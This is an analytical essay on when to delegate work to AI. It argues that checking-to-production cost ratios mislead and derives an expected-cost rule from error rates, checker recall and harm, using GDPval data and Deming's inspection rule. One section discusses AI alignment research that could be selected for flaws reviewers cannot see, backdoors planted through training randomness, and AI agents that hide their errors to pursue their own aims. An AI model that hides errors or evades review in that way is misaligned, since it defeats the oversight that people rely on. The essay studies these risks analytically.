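# Why the cost of checking AI work, compared with the cost of producing it, is not enough to decide what to delegate

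## The checking-cost rule and what it leaves out

People who use AI at work have to decide for each task whether to delegate it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write software, draft reports and carry out parts of scientific research. They work quickly and cheaply, but some of their output is wrong, so somebody usually checks it, which takes time.

A common rule of thumb compares two amounts of effort. The *production cost* (P) is the effort a competent person needs to do the task without AI. The *verification cost* (V) is the effort needed to check the AI's output once. The rule is to delegate when the *verification-to-production ratio* (V/P) is low, and to do the work yourself when it is close to one or higher, because checking would then use up the effort the AI saved.

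Puzzles best show the rule's appeal. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. That check doesn't show whether the site stores passwords safely. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the extreme case of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, which is practically impossible, although confirming them takes a split second. Cook argues that an unreliable generator is acceptable when the gap is that wide, because you can reject a wrong answer in a moment and ask again.

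Other tasks take as much work to check as to do, or more. In Wei's example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. The ratio sorts all these cases sensibly and requires only two numbers, which people can often guess before they start.

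OpenAI's researchers used a version of the rule to estimate savings in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on real work tasks from 44 occupations. In their version, an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, asks again if it is poor, and does the task by hand if no draft is satisfactory. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, reworks their figures. The expert alone needs 404 minutes per task. Review takes 109 minutes, a ratio of 0.27, if the time experts spent grading is a fair stand-in for review time. The *AI cost* (G), the cost of having the AI produce the output, is only about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.

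On those numbers, the work should go about 3.6 times faster. But graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work only 39% of the time, and when the expert has to redo the failures, the estimated speed-up falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo points out that this estimate still assumes perfect review. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

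### The programmers' grid

Programmers decide many times a day whether to delegate a task to AI, and some of them draw the decision as a grid. *Agentics*, a guest post by Clifford, the chief technology officer of the software company Nori, puts the cost to implement on one axis and the cost to verify on the other. The cost to implement is the time and expertise it takes to produce the code, and the cost to verify is the time and expertise it takes to confirm that the code is correct.

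| | Cheap to verify | Expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to implement** | Trivial either way | Take part in every step, so as to understand the code |
| **Expensive to implement** | Delegate freely | The trap: a strong temptation to delegate, then a check as demanding as the work |

The grid holds more information than the ratio. A task that takes little work to do and check can have the same ratio as one that takes a lot of work to do and check, yet Clifford is indifferent to delegating the first and warns against delegating the second. The second is tempting because an hour of a coding agent's time might replace days or weeks of programming. The developer therefore keeps trying, in the hope that one attempt comes out right, and then has to judge a large body of code without the understanding that writing it would have given.

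Clifford writes that AI has sharply cut the cost to implement while the cost to verify has fallen more slowly, or risen. Here "cost to implement" has shifted from P, the person's cost, to G, the machine's. If the cost to verify is divided by G, the ratio gets worse whenever G falls, even if neither the task nor the check has changed. Someone deciding whether to delegate would otherwise do the work by hand, so the divisor should be P.

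V can also change over time. Each feature that a team ships without putting matching effort into checking makes the next one harder to check, which Clifford calls verification debt. Teams can also lower V, because AI makes testing tools quick to build. On one project, Clifford added nightly automated stress tests with about two extra hours of work.

### Evaluation and generation in AI safety

Much more depends on the same idea in AI safety. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and there may be too much of it for human researchers to finish in time. One plan is to have AI do most of the research while people check it. Jan Leike (2022) defended this plan, which was OpenAI's at the time, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, partly by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation.

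He offers evidence from many fields. In computer science, a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone can tell, slow to find. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. His most specific example is NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to produce. Four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

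That is a ratio of roughly 0.01. The agreement is evidence that reviewers respond to something in the papers, but it is weaker evidence that they catch mistakes. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on five papers in eight. Committees can also agree on a flawed paper because both missed the same flaw.

Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard.

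Critics of the plan raised a more general objection. If developers train an AI to produce research proposals that human reviewers approve, they are selecting for whatever wins approval. That includes sound proposals and proposals whose flaws the reviewers cannot see. There may be far more of the flawed ones, since "looks good and is good" is a stricter condition than "looks good". The more strongly developers select for approval, the weaker the evidence it provides that a proposal is sound.

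Defenders of the plan answer that this counting argument would condemn human research equally, yet human research does make progress. They also argue that although a short review may be easy to fool, honest work may become the easier route to approval when the review is long and well-informed critics point out holes. Critics of the plan reply that human authors make honest mistakes, and that their work has seldom been selected for looking right while being wrong. Much of the disagreement is about how thorough the review is and how strongly the training process has optimised against it. V/P reflects the thoroughness of the review only as the effort of checking, and it leaves out the optimisation against it.

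Leike concedes part of the point. Someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. A reviewer who has never heard of the trick would see nothing wrong in the training code. If the reviewer suspects sabotage and so doesn't dare run the code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

Checks can also fail without an adversary. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, John Wentworth (2024) says he believes most things in an ordinary house, such as the keyboard, carpet and refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways the buyer never notices, so their makers have little reason to improve them. He expects delegated alignment research to disappoint in the same way.

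A commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguishes two ways an output can be hard to verify. In the first, the reviewer is unsure and can reject the work or ask for an explanation, which is fairly safe. The second is dangerous because the reviewer is sure but has overlooked something. The commenter thinks this is rare with a good reviewer, but asks whether the mistakes that do slip through would be catastrophic. That seems the right question, and comparing the effort of checking with the effort of producing the work cannot answer it.

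Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) narrows the claim by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, a clear metric shows whether something improved. In what he calls normal science, people test ideas with experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, people can only think about the work and argue over it. Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on the available tests, not on how deep the ideas are. Einstein's relativity doesn't count as conceptual research because mathematics and observation could test it.

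Philosophy and forecasts of the far future are conceptual in this sense. So is some alignment research, including overall strategies and, in part, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking AI's work in the experimental and formal areas, but much less so in conceptual ones, where people have a weak record of settling disagreements. The ratio can mislead badly for conceptual work. A strategy paper that took weeks to write may take an hour to read, and V is low partly because the reader then has nothing further to test the paper against.

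Carlsmith also notes that the consequences of missing an error vary. When researchers miss a bug in work on making AI more capable, a training run fails and they try again, but they may not get a second try after missing a flaw in a safety case.

### Two costs with two thresholds

The fullest economic treatment of the two costs does without the ratio. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost to automate a task keeps falling as computing power and data accumulate, while the cost to verify depends on scarce human experience. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can work across most intellectual tasks.)

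Each cost has its own threshold. Automation makes sense when its cost is below the human wage. Verification is affordable when its cost is below a verification budget, the most anyone will pay for safety on that task. Work that passes both tests is in what the paper calls the safe industrial zone. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify is in the runaway risk zone, where firms are tempted to deploy AI anyway. The other two zones contain work that AI cannot yet do cheaply: the artisan's work, which people can verify, and purely tacit work, which they cannot.

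Under the checking-cost rule, the cost to verify work includes more than the reviewer's time. It also grows with the time it takes to learn the outcome, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture-capital investment. Whoever approved the work is responsible for it throughout that time. By this measure, protein structures and mathematical proofs are easy to verify. Thalidomide was harder because chemists could make the drug before biologists could establish its long-term side effects.

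Time to discovery matters, but including it in V hides whether the problem is a laborious check or a slow discovery. A decision-maker needs to know which it is because the remedies differ.

The model is theoretical, and its equations treat verification as all or nothing. If checking a task fits the budget, the task counts as verified, as though the check caught every error. Catalini and colleagues make one exception, for AI that checks AI. They warn that two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors, so the work looks verified, at low cost, but still contains those errors.

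### The missing quantities

Suppose a company wants a script that finds duplicate customer records. Writing it by hand would take three hours, and reading one written by an AI would take fifteen minutes. One version flags suspected duplicates for a clerk to look at, and another deletes them. The two differ by a line or so, and the ratio of checking time to writing time is one to twelve for both.

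Now suppose both scripts treat a father and son with the same name and address as one person, and the reviewer is equally likely to miss the mistake in either. With the flagging script, the clerk has to clear some incorrect flags. With the deleting script, the son's orders and payments disappear overnight, and they are lost permanently if nobody notices before the company overwrites its backups. A manager who considers only the ratio would delegate both scripts with equal confidence.

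*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, draws the same contrast between flagging a database entry and deleting a database, and between drafting an email and sending one. Its list of eleven task characteristics has separate entries for verifiability, criticality (how severe the consequences of failure would be) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone).

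To compare the two scripts properly, a manager would need to trace the mistake from its origin to its consequences. The first quantity to consider is the *error rate* (e), the probability that an AI output contains an error that matters, which excludes errors like a misspelt comment in the code. The fair comparison is with the *human error rate* (h), the probability that the person's own work contains such an error when it is used. People easily forget h, but a programmer could have overlooked the father and son too.

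The next four terms describe checking and rework. *Recall* (r) is the share of faulty outputs that the checker catches. The *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of sound outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. It matters because a checker who rejected everything would have perfect recall but be useless. The *rejection rate* (k) is the share of all outputs that the checker sends back for rework, rightly or wrongly. The *residual error rate* (q) is the probability that an error remains after checking and rework, either because the checker missed it or because the person who redid the work made a new one.

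More checking of the same kind does not always help, because some errors can't be found that way. The highest recall it can reach is called the *recall ceiling*. Someone could read the duplicate-finding script ten times without learning that the customer list contains fathers and sons who share a name. Running the script on real records might reveal that in a minute.

*Harm* (H) is the expected loss from one error that reaches use, measured in the same unit as P and V, whether hours or money. As Lijo says, a wrong figure in a board memo should not be assigned the same harm as a wrong colour on a slide. No outsider can set that value for everyone, so Lijo's solution is to report the value of H at which delegating stops being worthwhile, called *break-even harm* here, and let readers judge their own stakes.

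*Lock-in* is the point after which the effects of an error can no longer be undone. For the deleted records, this is when the company overwrites the last good backup. If someone finds the mistake before then, the company can still repair the damage.

Recall and V are also linked, which makes a low ratio harder to trust. V depends partly on how much the checker chooses to examine, so it may be low because the check covers little. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief on three companies, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six, and so gets a better V/P despite being less careful.

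Lijo also ran an experiment with briefs of this kind, using an AI model as the reviewer. Some drafts contained one planted error, and the reviewer could look up a fixed number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The experiment assumed three minutes per lookup, so against ninety minutes of work by hand, one lookup gives a ratio of about 0.03 and nine give 0.30. The single lookup looks nine times better on the ratio, but it missed about two-thirds of the errors. These percentages are rough because the experiment used one reviewer model and 25 faulty drafts at each setting.

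## A delegation rule that counts missed errors

The flagging script and the deleting script have the same ratio of checking time to writing time, but a sensible manager would treat them differently. The manager can work out how differently by comparing each option's average cost in dollars over many similar tasks. That cost includes both the work and the harm from errors that nobody catches before the output is used.

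### The expected cost of each option

| Option | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|
| Do it yourself | P + hH |
| Delegate and use the output unchecked | G + eH |
| Delegate and check | G + V + kP + qH |

Someone who does the task alone spends P and makes an error with probability h, so the expected harm is hH. Using the AI's output unchecked replaces P with G, which is usually much smaller, and h with e, which is often larger.

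With a check, every output costs G + V, and a person redoes the rejected share k from scratch, which adds kP to the average cost. Errors remain in a share q of the finished work. The formulas for the two shares are:

k = er + (1 − e)f

q = e(1 − r) + kh

Suppose an AI does 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of them wrong (e = 0.10). The checker catches 80 of the faulty outputs (r = 0.8) and misses 20. The checker also rejects 45 of the 900 sound outputs (f = 0.05). The checker therefore sends back 125 tasks, so k is 0.125. The person who redoes them makes an error 1% of the time (h = 0.01), which adds 1.25 errors on average to the 20 that the checker missed. That leaves an average of 21.25 errors in 1,000 tasks, so q is 0.02125.

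### The corrected ratio

Delegating with a check costs less than doing the work yourself when

G + V + kP + qH < P + hH

Moving the rework and the remaining harm to the right and dividing by P gives

(G + V)/P < 1 − k − (q − h)H/P

The left side is the familiar ratio with the AI's own cost added. The right side is the highest value of that ratio at which delegating is still worthwhile. The checking-cost rule also needs a threshold for what counts as a "low" ratio, but people set it by intuition. In this rule, the threshold depends on the AI, the checker, the person and the stakes.

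The threshold starts at 1, which would be correct if the checker accepted every output and those outputs were as reliable as the person's own work. The decision to delegate would then depend only on whether producing and checking the output costs less than P.

Rework lowers the threshold by k. A rejected output costs G and V plus P, so delegating that task wasted G and V. An unreliable AI or an overcautious checker raises k. In the count above, more than a third of the rejected outputs were sound.

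The last term is the harm that delegation adds, divided by the production cost, P. It uses the difference between q and h because the person would have made some errors anyway. Dividing by P makes a given harm count for more on a small task. Suppose an error costs $50,000 and delegation adds one error per hundred tasks. The added harm is $500 per task, which is half the cost of a $1,000 task but ten times the cost of a $50 one. Delegating a two-line change to a script that deletes records can therefore be a poor choice, because it saves little work.

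The formulas assume that a rejected draft is useless, so redoing the task takes a person the full P. Redoing it takes less if parts of the draft are usable, but a misleading draft could make the person's version worse than usual. The formulas also use one value of H for everybody's errors, although an AI's mistakes may be more or less harmful than a person's. H is an average that depends partly on how soon someone finds the error, and an average is a poor guide when a single loss could be ruinous.

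### A worked example

This example uses the error rates from the count above and a task that costs $1,000 to do by hand and $200 to check, with a negligible AI cost. The ratio of checking cost to the cost of doing the task by hand is 0.2, so the checking-cost rule favours delegation.

Doing the task by hand costs $1,000 + 0.01H. Delegating it with a check costs $325 + 0.02125H, where the $325 is $200 for the check and $125 for rework. Delegation saves $675 of work per task but adds an average of 0.01125 errors, so the two options cost the same when the harm per error, H, is $675 / 0.01125 = $60,000.

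If an error costs $5,000, delegating with a check costs about $431 per task and working by hand costs $1,050. If an error costs $200,000, the figures are $4,575 and $3,000. Nothing about the task's ratio has changed between the two cases. (When an error costs less than about $4,100, even the check isn't worth its price, which raises the separate question of when to check at all.)

The next table keeps the price of the check at $200 and changes only the share of faulty outputs it catches.

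| Recall (r) | Rejection rate (k) | Residual error rate (q) | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.5% | 5.1% | $17,000 |
| 0.70 | 11.5% | 3.1% | $32,000 |
| 0.80 | 12.5% | 2.1% | $60,000 |
| 0.90 | 13.5% | 1.1% | $490,000 |
| 0.95 | 14.0% | 0.6% | None: delegating is better at any harm |

Every row has a ratio of 0.2, but the break-even harm ranges from $17,000 to no limit. It rises steeply near the bottom because the saving is divided by the difference between q and h, which shrinks towards zero. In those rows, a small mistake in estimating recall greatly changes the break-even harm. A manager who believes recall is 0.9 when it is really 0.8 will overestimate the break-even harm eightfold.

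By comparison, if the $200 check became free but still caught 80% of faulty outputs, the break-even harm would rise from $60,000 to only about $78,000. Above that figure, the threshold on the right side of the rule is negative, so no reduction in V can make delegation worthwhile. A check that cost twice as much but caught 90% would raise the break-even harm to about $340,000, even though its ratio of 0.4 looks worse.

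Higher recall increases the cost of rework because a checker who catches more errors sends more work back. In this example, one more percentage point of recall adds $1 of rework per task. It also prevents about one error per thousand tasks, which is worth $59 per task when an error costs $60,000.

### People make mistakes too

People make mistakes too, which is why the rule includes h. This is a common and fair reply to the objection that AI makes mistakes, but it answers the objection only if the delegated work, after checking and rework, has fewer errors than the person's own.

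After the check, either the checker accepts the AI's output or a person redoes the task, with the usual human error rate h. The residual error rate is therefore a weighted average of h and the error rate among accepted outputs, and it is below h exactly when accepted outputs are more reliable than the person's work. In the example, the checker accepts 875 outputs, of which 20 (about 2.3%) are faulty. The person's own error rate is 1%, so delegation adds errors. If the person got 3% of these tasks wrong, delegation with the same AI and checker would reduce errors.

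Setting q equal to h and solving for recall gives the point at which the stakes change sides:

r = (e − h + h(1 − e)f) / (e(1 − h))

In the example, this threshold is a recall of about 0.91. Higher stakes count against delegation when recall is below the threshold and in favour of it when recall is above. With a recall of 0.95 and a harm of $1 million, the task costs $11,000 by hand, nearly all of it expected harm, and $6,740 with delegation and a check. Doing the task by hand out of caution would therefore increase the expected harm.

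When false alarms and human errors are both rare, the recall needed is roughly 1 − h/e. If the AI errs ten times as often as the person, the checker has to catch about nine in ten of the AI's errors, and if it errs twice as often, about half.

So comparing e with h directly is misleading, because the safer choice also depends on how good the checker is. An AI that makes errors ten times as often as a person can be safer than the person if its checker is excellent, and one that makes them only three times as often can be more dangerous if its checker is poor.

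The comparison also has to include any review the person's work would get. Many employers have a colleague review important work whoever wrote it. In that case h should be the error rate after the review, and P should include the reviewer's time. Suppose the $200 check, with its recall of 0.8, also applies to work done by hand. The person's error rate then falls from 1% to about 0.26%, but the cost of doing the task by hand rises to about $1,258. The lower error rate favours doing the task by hand and the higher cost favours delegating it, so the break-even harm falls only from $60,000 to about $50,000.

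### What GDPval prices and what it leaves out

OpenAI's GDPval test supplies dollar figures for several of these quantities. An expert's time costs $361 per task on average, and a review costs $86. GPT-5's drafts cost less than a dollar each, which makes the model 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody reviews them. The test's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), gives a rounder figure of 100 times cheaper for the leading models and states that this leaves out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the result into a workplace.

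The paper puts some of that work back. In the version that Patwardhan and colleagues call "try 1 time, then fix it", the expert gives up on the model after one poor draft. If w is the share of drafts that are good enough, the expected cost is

G + V + (1 − w)P

Paying for the review alone reduces GPT-5's cost advantage from 474 times to about 4 times. GPT-5's win rate is 39%, so the expert also has to redo the other 61% of tasks, which adds $220 per task when averaged over all tasks. That leaves an advantage of 1.18 times, or $54 saved on a $361 task.

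This is the corrected rule with k equal to 1 − w and no term for harm. Delegation then saves money when the cost of producing and checking the work, divided by the cost of doing it by hand, is below w. GPT-5 meets this condition with a ratio of 0.24. The older GPT-4o has almost the same ratio but wins only 12.5% of comparisons, and using it costs 11% more than doing all the work by hand. A tool with a low ratio can therefore lose money even when its errors do no harm.

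Patwardhan and colleagues also price repeated attempts, in which the expert asks for up to n drafts before giving up:

(G + V) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿP

The fraction is the average number of drafts the expert reviews, and the last term is the cost of working by hand if all n drafts fail. With no limit on attempts, GPT-5's advantage rises to 1.63 times. Each attempt costs about $87 and has a 39% chance of saving $361, for an average gain of $54. With GPT-4o, each attempt loses about $41 on average, so more attempts increase the expected loss.

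These estimates may be too low or too high. Patwardhan and colleagues note that an expert who adjusts the prompt after a poor draft should get a better one next time and review it faster. They leave out the time people spend reviewing each other's work, and the possibility that the expert's version is bad too. However, GPT-5 wins less often on longer tasks, which cost more to redo. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average task cost therefore understates the cost of rework, and the true saving may be less than $54.

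The bigger omission is the cost of catastrophic mistakes, though Patwardhan and colleagues give some evidence of how common such mistakes are. They took the AI drafts that had lost to the expert's version and asked other experts to rate how bad each one was. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the AI's draft was better. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

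The 61% failure rate is a poor estimate of e because much of it reflects taste and presentation. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, they would redo about 18% of tasks and the saving would be about $210. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' complaints by type and found factual errors in 2.2% of GPT-5's drafts, missing content in 5.4% and broken formatting in 5.1%. Anyone can see broken formatting at a glance. The 2.2% includes only factual errors that a grader noticed and wrote down, so the real rate is probably higher.

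### Break-even harm for GDPval tasks

The break-even harm can be roughly estimated from the figures of Patwardhan and colleagues, who do not calculate it themselves. The estimate here counts only catastrophic failures as errors and assumes that experts never make catastrophic mistakes.

If 61% of GPT-5's drafts fail and 3% of the failures are catastrophic, about 1.8% of all drafts are catastrophic. A reviewer with a recall of 0.9 misses a tenth of those, or about 0.183% of all drafts. Dividing the $54 saving per draft by that rate gives a break-even harm of about $30,000 per missed catastrophic failure. The break-even harm falls to about $15,000 at a recall of 0.8 and about $6,000 at 0.5.

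Those figures are low for a wrong diagnosis or a fraud, but probably high enough for most of the work of a concierge or an order clerk, which GDPval also includes. Counting the catastrophic mistakes that human experts make raises the figures somewhat. If experts make one per thousand tasks, for example, the figure at a recall of 0.9 becomes about $37,000.

Asking for more drafts barely changes the break-even harm, because each attempt has the same expected gain of $54 and the same chance of letting a catastrophic draft through. With no limit on attempts, an expert reviews about 2.6 drafts per task, so the saving and the risk are both about 2.6 times as large as with one attempt. The old advice to reject a bad answer and ask again is safe only when the reviewer reliably recognises bad answers.

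AI models have improved considerably since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 70.9% of tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. The paper's 39% therefore almost certainly includes ties too, which would make it comparable with the newer figures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

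The following table shows the calculation repeated with those win rates, the same 2025 costs, and the assumption that 3% of each model's failures are catastrophic.

| Model | Wins or ties | Cost advantage | Saving per task | Break-even harm, r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18× | $54 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.76× | $156 | $160,000 | $80,000 | $32,000 |
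| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.88× | $169 | $190,000 | $97,000 | $39,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.29× | $203 | $340,000 | $170,000 | $69,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.56× | $220 | $490,000 | $240,000 | $97,000 |

The break-even harm rises about sixteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The saving is four times as large because the expert redoes fewer tasks, and catastrophic drafts are a quarter as common because fewer drafts fail. The ratio of checking cost to production cost does not change. The newer models' running costs per task are unknown, but they matter little because GPT-5.5 would still save $210 at $10 a draft.

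The 3% is the weakest assumption. It comes from GPT-5, and better models may have mostly stopped making harmless mistakes. If catastrophic drafts were still as common as with GPT-5, at 1.8% of all drafts, the break-even harm for GPT-5.5 at a recall of 0.9 would be about $120,000 rather than $490,000. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If recall also fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the break-even harm would be about $24,000, lower than GPT-5's. A much better model can therefore leave an expert with less room to delegate safely, although no published data show whether this has happened.

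The strongest models of late 2026 probably win even more often, but OpenAI's later announcements don't give a comparable number. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a variant of the test that uses head-to-head comparisons to give each model an Elo rating. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a later model, have no GDPval result. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866 points, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. These ratings only compare models with each other, so they can't show how often an expert would have to redo the work.

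### Choosing between a human and a machine as the checker

Engineers weighed errors this way long before language models. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives an expected-value criterion, like the rule above, for deciding whether a person or an automated system should watch for failures. It requires the prior probability of a failure, the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm for both the person and the machine, and the losses and gains from wrong and right decisions.

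Applied to checking AI work, and with only the costs included, the comparison is between two values of

e(1 − r) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − e)f × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a tenth of outputs are faulty, a miss costs $20,000 more than a catch, and a false alarm causes $1,000 of unnecessary rework. A human checker catches 80% of faulty outputs and rejects 5% of sound ones. An automated checker catches 90% but rejects 30% of sound ones. The expected cost of errors per output is slightly lower with the human, at $445 compared with $470. If a miss instead costs $60,000 more than a catch, the automated checker has the lower expected cost, at $870 compared with $1,245. If a miss still costs that much but only one output in fifty is faulty, the human has the lower expected cost again, at $289 compared with $414, because a larger share of the automated checker's alarms are false. Which checker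 is better depends on the fault rate and the cost of a miss, so knowing which is cheaper to run is not enough to choose between them.

Sheridan and Parasuraman treat the prior probability of failure as independent of the choice. That makes sense for an engine, which is equally likely to fail whoever is watching. But delegating work changes the probability of an error from h to e. Their criterion works for choosing a checker, and the corrected rule also covers choosing who does the work. They also discuss criteria other than expected value, which matter most when a loss is too large to average out.

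### Delegating to an agent with different aims

The discussion so far has treated all errors alike, whatever their cause. Some come from ignorance, but an AI may also err because it pursues something other than what its user wants. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it is rational to delegate to such an agent. People already delegate to financial advisers, who want fees their clients would rather not pay, because the adviser's skill benefits them more than the difference in aims harms them.

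One of their examples shows the trade-off. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 points on average. She could instead let Bob decide. Bob sees one of the values that is not in the box, which helps. But his payoff from opening it is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability, so he is sometimes too keen to open the box and sometimes too reluctant.

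If Bob decides, Alice averages 1.92 points across the twelve equally likely cases. If Bob wanted exactly what she wants, she would average 2.33. His extra knowledge gains her 0.33 points, but the difference in their aims loses her 0.42, so she should decide for herself, though the margin is small. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own scoring method. They find a much wider gap, but only because their total for Bob omits two gains that appear in their list of cases.

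A slightly better-informed or better-aligned Bob would reverse the answer, so an agent doesn't need perfect aims to be worth using for a particular kind of decision. Being willing to delegate every possible decision requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that it is rational only if you would adopt the agent's preferences once you learned what it believes and wants. Even when the agent shares your aims, you need what they call total trust, which means that whenever you learn the agent expects an option to be worth at least some amount, you come to expect it to be worth at least that amount too.

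Narrow delegation can work without that much agreement. Adapting their example, suppose a timid forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. You know the forecaster is timid, and without the forecast you would put the chance of rain at 50%. The forecaster will refuse to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, even when you would know from the forecast that the ticket was sure to win. Yet letting the forecaster decide whether to buy such tickets, at any price, is never worse on average than deciding without the forecast, and for a 50-cent ticket it gains you an average of 25 cents. This supports deciding what to delegate one type of task at a time, as the corrected rule does, and good values of e and r for one task are weak grounds for delegating another.

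Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, the set of decisions it has access to. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and aims, but Alice can choose only among three boxes, while Bob has access to two more that always yield points. Averaged over the boxes each might face, Alice gets 0.67 points and Bob gets 1.90. She would gain by delegating to Bob even if doing so took a point off her score. Wider reach can also be harmful, since an AI may get into situations its user would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

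The corrected rule uses P, so it applies only when a person could do the task. When nobody can, the alternative to delegating is to go without the result, and nobody can redo a rejected output. Delegating is then worthwhile if the value of a sound result, multiplied by the probability (1 − e)(1 − f) that the AI produces one and the checker accepts it, is greater than G + V + e(1 − r)H. With the figures from the worked example and a harm of $60,000, the result would have to be worth at least about $1,640. The ratio of checking to production cost is meaningless here because there is no production cost to divide by.

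Nobody checks Bob's decisions in these models, so they extend the option of delegating unchecked. With a checker, a difference between the agent's aims and the user's can raise e in the corrected rule. It can also raise H if the agent's errors favour its own aims, and lower r if the agent benefits from hiding its errors.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could sometimes learn whether to delegate by trying it repeatedly and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice. They add that this works less well as the stakes rise. A company can learn how reliably an AI drafts newsletters by letting it draft a hundred, but it needs estimates of e and r before letting an AI delete customer records.

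## When to check, and how thoroughly

Once an AI has produced a draft, P matters only as the cost of redoing the draft if it is faulty. To decide whether to check it, the user can compare the cost of a check with the harm the check is likely to prevent. A one-line dosage instruction takes about as long to check as to write, which is a poor ratio, but a hospital would be reckless to print the AI's version unchecked because a wrong dose could harm a patient.

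Factories have faced the same decision for decades, because suppliers deliver parts and some of the parts are faulty.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for when to inspect parts in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with two of his examples. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the extra cost when workers find a defective part only after building it into a product. (Neither is related to the rejection rate k.) The company should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above k1/k2, and otherwise inspect none.

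An inspection costs k1 for every part but saves k2 only when the part is defective. If p is the share of defective parts, the average gain from inspecting one is p × k2 − k1. When the parts are alike and the quality of one gives no information about the next, this gain is the same for every part. If it is positive, a company that inspects one part in ten gives up nine-tenths of the benefit. If it is negative, inspecting one in ten still loses money, though less than inspecting them all.

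In the first example, a television maker buys circuits of which 0.015% are defective. Testing a circuit costs $0.30, and repairing a television with a bad circuit costs $30, so testing saves money only if more than 1% of circuits are defective. The company tested every circuit anyway. Each test prevented less than half a cent of repairs on average, so the company lost about $0.296 per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 circuits.

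The second example is a department store where checking a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a mistake later costs $500. Checking pays if more than 0.05% of transactions are wrong. The actual figure is 0.1%, so each $0.25 check saves $0.50 on average, and the store should check every transaction even though 999 checks in 1,000 will find nothing.

Neither calculation uses the cost of making a circuit or processing a transaction. Even the price of a replacement circuit cancels out, because the company has to replace a bad circuit whether it finds it early or late.

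### What the rule takes for granted

Deming's rule covers one kind of part at a time and requires a supply of replacements. The company must also test the finished product, and the product must fail that test exactly when the part is defective. This limits the damage from a bad circuit, because the company always finds it before the television leaves the factory. A mistake in an AI-drafted contract might be found two years later in court, or never. For AI work, the extra cost of finding an error late is H − P, where H is the harm from a missed error and P is the cost of redoing the work when the checker catches the error.

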